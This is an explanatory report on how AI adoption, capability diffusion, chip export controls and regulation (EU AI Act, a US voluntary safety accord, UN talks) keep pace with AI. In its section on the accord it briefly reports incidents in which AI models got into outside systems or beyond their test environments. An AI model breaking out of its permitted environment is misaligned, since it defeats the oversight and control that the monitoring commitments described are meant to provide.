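Data on firms mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large firms, the share was about 55%. Misra and colleagues cite a much higher figure from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 78% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. A company can count towards that figure even if only its marketing department uses AI. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect on their firm's productivity.

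More than half of the Americans in Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey used generative AI, but workers spent only 5.7% of their working hours using it in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. They reported saving time equal to 1.6% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor use earlier results from this survey to argue that comparisons with the personal computer are misleading. Generative AI reached more people sooner, but trying a free chatbot takes much less commitment than buying a computer.

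A Microsoft survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, in ten countries, suggests that employers make a large difference. The benefits workers perceived were linked more than twice as strongly to company culture, support from managers and the handling of talent as to workers' own attitudes and behaviour, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). The survey did not measure output or include people who had not adopted AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists management and institutions, along with electricity and skills, among the things that hold countries back. It recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, task-specific AI tools to local languages and needs instead of building frontier models.

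Software development is the clearest exception. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, developers uploaded changes 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier. Merged code contributions associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Programmers already tested code automatically and reviewed one another's changes, so they could start using agents without much reorganisation. More uploads do not necessarily mean better software, but such fast change is hard to reconcile with a general rule that organisations take decades to adapt.

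The generative AI industry's estimated revenue in June, $175 billion a year, was less than 0.2% of world economic output, which is consistent with a technology at an early stage. But if revenue tripled each year for three more years, it would reach about 4% of current output, and few earlier technologies have grown that large so quickly. Most of the evidence for slow adoption dates from 2025 or covers years before today's agents existed. It shows that organisations were slow to benefit from chatbots, but it is not yet clear whether they will be as slow to benefit from systems that can finish a day's work unsupervised.

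The history of earlier technologies suggests tracking how much people use AI as well as how many have tried it. In a study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter delays for newer ones. For generative AI, that delay has almost disappeared wherever people have the internet and governments and developers allow access. But Comin and another economist, Martí Mestieri, later found that poorer countries had been getting new technologies sooner but had fallen further behind richer ones in how intensively they used them. Microsoft's series doesn't show whether this is happening with AI, because it counts a student who opens a chatbot once the same as a company that runs agents all day.

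## How does the ability to build advanced AI spread?

People can use AI almost anywhere with an internet connection, but very few organisations can build a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of every other country. Other developers catch up by reading the leaders' research, hiring their staff, copying their models, and buying or renting the same chips.

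| Channel | What others gain | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods and designs | Training data, working code, most failed experiments |
| Staff who move | Practical know-how, including what didn't work | Data, code and chips |
| Open-weight releases | A finished model to run and modify | Usually the training data and much of the method |
| Distillation | Behaviour similar to the original model's | The original weights and training data |
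| Rented cloud computing | Use of chips for a time | Ownership, and control over future access |
| Chip sales | Hardware the buyer keeps | The ability to design and make the next generation |

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026, shows that only some of what goes into building advanced AI spreads to other developers. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai adapted a method from its rival DeepSeek that reduces the processing needed for long inputs. Z.ai then published the model's weights for anyone to use, even commercially, but not the training data or the methods specific to GLM-5.2.

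A founder of Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, previously worked at Google and Meta, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Engineers who change jobs often know which experiments failed, and can save their new employer from repeating them.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A company can distil a closed model without seeing its weights by sending it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. The new model learns from worked solutions that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

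Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 200 billion tokens, only about half a percent of the text needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's at the Chinchilla ratio, but a very large set of examples for the later stages of training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly expects the fight against distillation to affect updates to existing models first, and a shortage of chips to do more to delay entirely new ones.

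Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design. But GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. It is therefore fairly well established that they use distillation, but nobody outside these companies knows how much it contributes to their models' performance.

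Distillation is hard to prevent unless every leading developer blocks it. A source told Reuters that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of 4 to 7 months for earlier models, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model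 released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from fewer tests.

The gap in general capability was smaller. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

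Researchers can time the gap only after an open model has matched an older closed one, so these measurements describe past gaps. *How far behind are open models?* notes that the first model to pass a given score tends to have been a little lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so this luck may exaggerate the lag. On the other hand, two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will do the same. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

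Which model ranks higher also depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known security flaws but trailed both on a test of exploiting them.

The general gap may have grown since May. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and suggests that recent setbacks in China could extend the gap to nine. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Part of this difference comes from a recent change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index.

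### Cheaper to copy, dearer to lead

A capability becomes cheaper to reproduce as algorithms and chips improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, the cost of reaching that capability falls by a factor of 4.5 each year. But if the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, those runs become 3.3 times as expensive each year, even with better chips. The table starts from a training run that costs $100 million.

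| Years from now | Cost of matching today's best model | Cost of training the new best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $22 million | $333 million |
| 2 | $4.9 million | $1.1 billion |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $3.7 billion |

Over time, more organisations can build AI that was recently at the frontier, but fewer can build the most advanced AI. After three years, a university might be able to afford the old frontier capability, while only a handful of companies could pay for the new one.

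Real models show even faster falls in the compute needed. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth as much as GPT-4, and scored at least 20 points higher on the capability index. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less training compute, but Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the true saving could be much smaller. Threefold yearly progress in algorithms would have cut compute by only a factor of 1.7 between the two releases. Distillation may account for some of the rest, and better data probably helped. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that a model called OLMo 3.1 Think matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters because its training data was carefully selected.

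The cost of a copy also excludes the earlier research that made the copy possible. A follower can skip many failed experiments because the leader has already shown what works.

Open models can also be cheap to run. At advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

### Who has the computing power?

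About 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing was in the United States in 2025 and less than 5% in the European Union, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Epoch AI put China's share at 15% in May of that year.

Ownership of AI computing power is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total.

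Location and ownership can differ, because an American company may build its data centres abroad. Chinese companies own about 11% of the total, measured by power use, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates of Chinese ownership. A Chinese developer may also rent chips that are outside China and owned by a foreign company.

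Europe 2031 forecasts that China will own about 15% of the total in 2031, Europe 5%, and all other countries except the United States 11%. That would leave 69% for the United States.

### Hubs that states can use

This concentration lets some governments pressure others. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the idea of "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. They argued that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can cut an opponent off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

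*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) applies this theory to AI, since most of the world depends on a few chip designers, factories and cloud companies. The comparison with banking works better for rented computing than for chip sales. A bank needs SWIFT for each new payment, and a cloud provider can similarly cut off a customer at any time. But a chip keeps working after delivery and its owner can resell it, so a government can stop future sales much more easily than it can take back chips already sold.

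### US controls on chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups with different access to chips. The Trump administration dropped it four months later. In January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie, the government began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

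Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips after the controls tightened. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips there and planned to take the finished models home.

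A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide companies from China and certain other countries with more computing than roughly 750 H100s can supply. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading chips over several connected sites. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew who they were. The rule is an example of the panopticon effect, because anyone who wants American chips has to help reveal who uses them.

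The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now require licences, with exceptions for some American companies.

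A developer could still do useful work below the limit. Running at a third of full speed, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3.2's training run in a little over six months, but they would need more than 60 years to repeat Grok 4's. The rule therefore hinders frontier training much more than it hinders reproducing older capabilities with little compute.

Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's export bureau had said computing services fell outside its rules, and had asked Congress for a new law on remote access. The bureau now says its 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements.

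### Smuggled chips

Some Chinese buyers obtain the chips themselves illegally. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but customs records can disagree for other reasons, and they don't prove which chips the servers contained.

At $28,000 per H100, $3.2 billion would buy about 114,000 chips, or fewer after paying for the rest of each server. That would be less than 1% of the world's AI computing power but enough for several large training runs.

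Malaysia is only one possible route. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, looked at six months of government records and concluded that its count almost certainly understates the number of diverted chips. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. That total does not show how much of the hardware, if any, ended up in China.

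### Slower rivals or faster self-sufficiency?

Moonshot is the clearest sign that the November rule could slow Chinese developers. It trains its models on rented computing, mostly overseas. A source told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all overseas access, because capacity in China could not replace it. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. The company has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing in Europe.

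An unnamed source made this forecast about a complete cut-off, which has not happened. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is also late, but the rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay, so the rule can have caused little of it. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation and said the rule might cause a further delay.

The main argument against the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, Z.ai is working with Huawei, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs. Reliability matters as much as speed because a fault in one chip can hold up thousands of others waiting for its results.

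China is still far behind in computing capacity. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The Horinger site's capacity is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what buyers could have obtained through the suspected smuggling via Malaysia.

Chinese developers achieved the four-month gap in the first half of 2026 partly with Nvidia chips that they had bought, rented or smuggled, so it doesn't show how they would do without those chips or prove that more than three years of controls had failed. Even with those chips, shortages had visible effects. Mint reports that Moonshot acknowledged complaints about how slowly Kimi K2 ran after its launch in 2025. Mint also gives the shortage as one reason Chinese companies publish their weights, since customers can then run the models on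 chips that the developer doesn't have to supply. If so, the controls have helped to spread open-weight models around the world.

Both claims about the controls can be true. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to outside pressure later. The short-term effect is better supported because China has no quick replacement for Nvidia chips. It is harder to know how much the controls have sped up China's chip industry, because the government was already subsidising it before 2022.

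The value of a delay depends on how quickly AI changes the world. At the recent rate of 14 index points a year, six extra months between releases would set Moonshot back about 7 points, almost as much as the gap in early 2026. A delay that long could be decisive if AI starts to speed up AI research. If organisations take decades to put AI to full use, whether China can make its own advanced chips in the 2030s may matter more than whether one model is late in 2027.

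### Europe and the Gulf

The European Union wants to build large computing centres that it calls AI gigafactories. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, but a year later construction had not begun on any of the centres. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by December. Carnegie finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

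Delays are a large part of the problem. Carnegie estimates that a data centre takes about 42 months from approval to operation in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. In its model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, which is more than the site would lose if electricity prices doubled. Europe also lacks other things it needs to build frontier models. Negele and colleagues find that its start-ups get only a small share of global AI funding and that few top researchers work there.

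The Gulf states have plenty of money and energy, and they build quickly. In May 2025, President Trump's visit to the region produced a series of deals for Nvidia chips and data centres, and Saudi Arabia announced a state-backed AI company called Humain. War has since made investing in the region riskier. In Carnegie's model, the Emirates rank first of ten countries for returns on data centres in peacetime, but sixth if a long conflict delays construction by a year and raises building and insurance costs. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site in the Emirates.

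These data centres also leave their host countries dependent on the United States. Under the November rule, sales of advanced chips to the Emirates need a US licence unless they involve only approved companies. Ereli uses the term "bandwagoning" for the strategy of gaining computing power now and accepting that future supplies depend on good relations with the United States.

Ereli recommends that countries without a chip industry focus on what they can build, such as AI systems adapted to their own languages and laws, and data centres for running models. Open-weight models make this much easier, because a government can keep a copy that no foreign company can withdraw. The government would still depend on foreign developers for improvements, which they may not always share freely. In August, for example, Z.ai was giving access to GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

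## Why do laws and institutions fall behind?

The US rule on rented chips took effect about 20 months after Chinese engineers reportedly used such chips in Malaysia. Technology tends to change faster than the rules that govern it, and legal scholars call this kind of delay the pacing problem. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) traces the argument to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who wrote in 2011 that technical change was overtaking regulators. As a result, some new products fall under old rules that don't suit them or under no rules at all.

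Governments have less time to react to AI than to earlier products. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in 1980 that a new technology is hard to control at every stage. Early on, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to choose the right rules. Waiting for better evidence does not solve the problem, because by the time the effects are clear, companies, investors and users depend on the technology and resist changes to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars, which governments started to make cleaner only after millions of polluting ones were on the road.

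Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI. The European Commission drafted its AI law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By 2026 more than a billion people had used generative AI, and the largest cloud companies had debts and other commitments of more than $4 trillion. A rule that sharply reduced the use of AI would now hurt lenders and shareholders as well as developers.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and power. The timing assumption, that a technology has one early stage and one late stage, fits AI poorly because developers release substantially new systems every few months. A government can be late in regulating chatbots but still early in regulating agents that work for days without supervision.

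### Causes of delay

Governments often lack the information they need. Developers can test a model long before outsiders see it, but even developers are very unsure about future risks and uses, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The United Nations set up a scientific panel partly to fill this gap. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's warning in July that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

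Procedure adds years even when lawmakers agree on the problem. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, points to the layers of national and regional institutions that slow legislation in the European Union. Technical standards also take time. A law may require a system to be accurate and secure, but companies need a standard that specifies how to test for this. The international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to write, which Chris Meserole, head of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, called far too long.

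AI is also a global industry, while laws are mostly national. A country can set conditions for selling a model to its residents, but it has much less influence over how a foreign company trains that model. An international agreement could help if governments could check that others were complying. Satellites can find a large data centre, as CFG notes, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a chatbot or a military system.

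Companies also lobby against rules. During the final negotiations on the EU's AI law, industry groups tried to keep large general-purpose models out of it, according to Verfassungsblog. Big technology companies have also repeatedly threatened to withdraw their services from whole regions, according to CFG. But in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the US government for guardrails, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

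Finally, governments fear losing to rivals. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," President Trump said in September (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). A government that believes this may reject a safety rule it would accept if every other country adopted it too. The same fear can speed up other laws, such as American controls on chip exports to China.

The remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. Hiring more engineers helps a regulator that lacks information, but it won't change the mind of a government that has decided not to regulate.

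### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI with a single law. The table adds a few well-known milestones to dates from the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
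| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| June 2026 | Parliament and Council approve the postponement |
| August 2026 | Original date for the main high-risk duties |
| December 2027 | New date for most high-risk systems |
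| August 2028 | New date for high-risk systems built into products |

The original proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses and put strict duties on high-risk ones, such as helping police assess whether someone will reoffend. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, meet data quality requirements and check that it complies before selling it.

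This approach worked badly for language models, which have no single purpose. The same model can write a poem, fix a program and rank job applicants. The 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose AI, so Parliament and Council added a chapter on it during the negotiations. The dispute over whether to include the most powerful models lasted until the last weeks of talks in December 2023.

The EU approved the change to the Act in a little over seven months, compared with more than three years for the original law. The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives 27 July as the date the changes took effect, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

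The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and other support for companies were not ready, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Pala (2026) reports that industry and member states also doubted that companies and regulators could comply in time. Slow work on standards thus held up a law that had itself taken years. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only gained time, because a later deadline doesn't change the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems.

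The amendment also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply. It did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

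### Comparing the Act with training compute

The compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. The Act took 3.3 years to go from proposal to law, and the postponement lasts 16 months, or 1.33 years. At that rate, training compute grows by these factors:

from proposal to entry into force: 5^3.3 ≈ 200

during the postponement: 5^1.33 ≈ 8.5

People who draft a law on AI models should therefore expect it to apply to models far larger than any they have seen. The 2021 proposal failed in this way because its drafters wrote it for the specialised systems of the time.

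Compute is an input, and capability grows at a different rate, so these factors do not mean that the law fell 200 times further behind. The UN panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, which would be a 5- to 16-fold increase over the 16 months of the postponement. Task length is also a poor measure of harm, and a law does not have to grow with the technology to remain adequate, since a rule such as a ban on deceiving customers applies equally to small and large models.

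The second comparison is also a mismatch, because the high-risk duties that the EU postponed depend on how people use a system, not on how much compute went into it. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants does more harm as more employers adopt it, even if it is far from the frontier. Use by firms is therefore a better measure for these duties. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% to 20% in a year. At that pace it would grow by about 70% during the postponement, far less than 8.5-fold. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, where training compute matters most, was not postponed.

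### How fixed thresholds age

That chapter of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, developers of models below this threshold mainly have to document them and respect copyright. Developers of models above it also have to assess risks, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission.

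The threshold of 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier when lawmakers chose it. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, had used about twice that much compute. Two years later, Grok 4 used 50 times the threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably passed it, including Meta's largest Llama 3 model, whose weights anyone can download. The true number is uncertain because many developers keep their training compute secret.

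Raising the threshold would only delay the problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025.

| By the start of | Slow growth | Middle forecast | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

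The slow case assumes that investment levels off once companies finish the data centres already under construction. Even so, the number of models grows about sixfold in three years. The forecast counts a model and its later variants as one, so a regulator who had to review each variant would have more work. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

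The EU's training-compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models, but it also misses some capable ones, because capabilities take less compute to reproduce over time. DeepSeek-V3.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, yet it was trained with less than half the threshold amount of compute.

Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on the kind of risk. If the main worry is that the newest models may have abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. If the worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, the threshold should fall, because developers can reach that ability with less compute every year. Regulators who want to address both risks therefore need more than one threshold.

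Compute is still useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The Commission also has some room to adapt, since the Act lets it change the threshold or designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) cites the Act's attention to capabilities and impact as a reason to think it will stay relevant.

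The Commission can make such changes through delegated acts, which skip the full legislative process. Verfassungsblog recommends using them widely to speed up regulation, but acknowledges that this would weaken democratic legitimacy because unelected officials would make more of the decisions. Parliament and the Council keep some control, since either can object to a delegated act before it takes effect.

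### Voluntary rules in the United States

The US government has relied on voluntary agreements, which it can change much faster than a law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials use a classified process to decide which models are covered, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licences. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't specify what the government should evaluate during those 30 days. In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework behind the scheme (ARI, 2026).

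Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, went further on 29 September by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the promises to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got into outside systems or beyond their test environments.

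The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to hold a first review by that date too. An auditor may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check against.

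The Accord's first deadline is three months after signing, which is very quick compared with the AI Act. But the Accord has no penalties and does not say who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply. Trump called it "morally binding". He also created a task force of senior officials, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that, as of October, nothing the government had released gave the task force a role in enforcing the Accord.

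The signatories accept that turning their promises into law may eventually make sense. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. The administration's legislative proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). TNW reported in October that Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress that safety advocates called weaker than the main bill already there.

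In the meantime, states have filled part of the gap. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish their safety plans. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* noted in 2025 that the federal government alone might not be able to free companies from the growing number of such laws. If Congress overrode these laws without binding replacements, developers would have fewer legal duties than they do now.

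### Talks at the United Nations

International rules are further away. In July 2026 all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion that cannot pass binding rules. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that. The scientific panel that advises the Dialogue has a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise its evidence.

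The participants also disagree about priorities, which faster UN procedures would not resolve. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments' top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills and infrastructure to use and govern AI, while most other groups put safety first.

The two leading AI powers have been building alternatives. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare minerals. American officials spoke in Geneva, but they had already announced the "rejection of global governance" at a summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Still,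 all G20 members, including China, endorsed non-binding, US-backed principles in 2026 that advise countries against creating new agencies to regulate AI.

### Is the law really too slow?

It is hard to say how far behind the law is, because there is no agreed measure of adequate regulation. Most indices of AI governance count laws, strategies or official documents, which can increase in number without preventing any harm. Counting harms would be better, but nobody knows how many would have occurred without a given law.

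By historical standards, lawmakers have reacted quickly to AI. The United States passed its first federal law on aviation safety in 1926, more than 22 years after the first powered flight. The EU's AI Act entered into force 20 months after ChatGPT's release, although the EU had started working on it before the release. This comparison is too generous to today's lawmakers, because few people had flown by 1926, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users soon after the Act entered into force. Still, legislatures probably haven't become slower.

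Some of the delay is also deliberate. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, and the Trump administration chose voluntary promises even when some of the companies involved were asking for binding rules. The pacing problem doesn't explain these decisions well, because governments could have made them differently. They may have had good reasons. CFG worries that the AI Act came too early and could commit the EU to rules that don't match how AI develops. The 2021 proposal supports that worry, because it had no provisions on general-purpose models and a faster legislature would have passed it that way.

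Governments have moved quickest when they could use powers they already had. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked it under existing privacy law. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of existing consumer protection law. The agency had opened the investigation only that summer. The export rule on rented chips also relies on existing powers, although its legal basis is uncertain.

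Older laws, however, are better suited to responding to harm than to preventing it. Privacy and consumer agencies can act against a company that misuses data or misleads its customers, but they generally cannot use those powers to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that regulation often does catch up. Rich democracies have greatly reduced many kinds of pollution, usually after early political defeats. They have also made flying very safe and kept deaths from nuclear power far below what people feared in the 1970s. Nuclear plants are complex, but there are few of them, and competent organisations run them with several layers of protection.

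Training frontier models resembles nuclear power in one helpful respect, because only a few companies can do it, in a small number of very large data centres. Using AI is more like the cases the article describes as hard to manage, where a technology has broad, loosely defined abilities and the danger depends on how people respond to it. Catching up also works only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. A government that acts two years late can still stop employers from using an unfair hiring program, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

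## Can the process still be slowed?

Governments that can't write rules as fast as AI improves could try to slow the improvement instead. Some people think this is hopeless, because they expect that if a technology is useful, someone will eventually build it. Scholars call this kind of view technological determinism. Hardly anyone now defends its extreme form, in which what people want has no effect on how technology develops, but some of the weaker forms are hard to dismiss.

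### Would someone build it anyway?

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, which is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". Under this conjecture, neglecting one line of research would only delay the result, because general advances would in time make the neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort could produce it.

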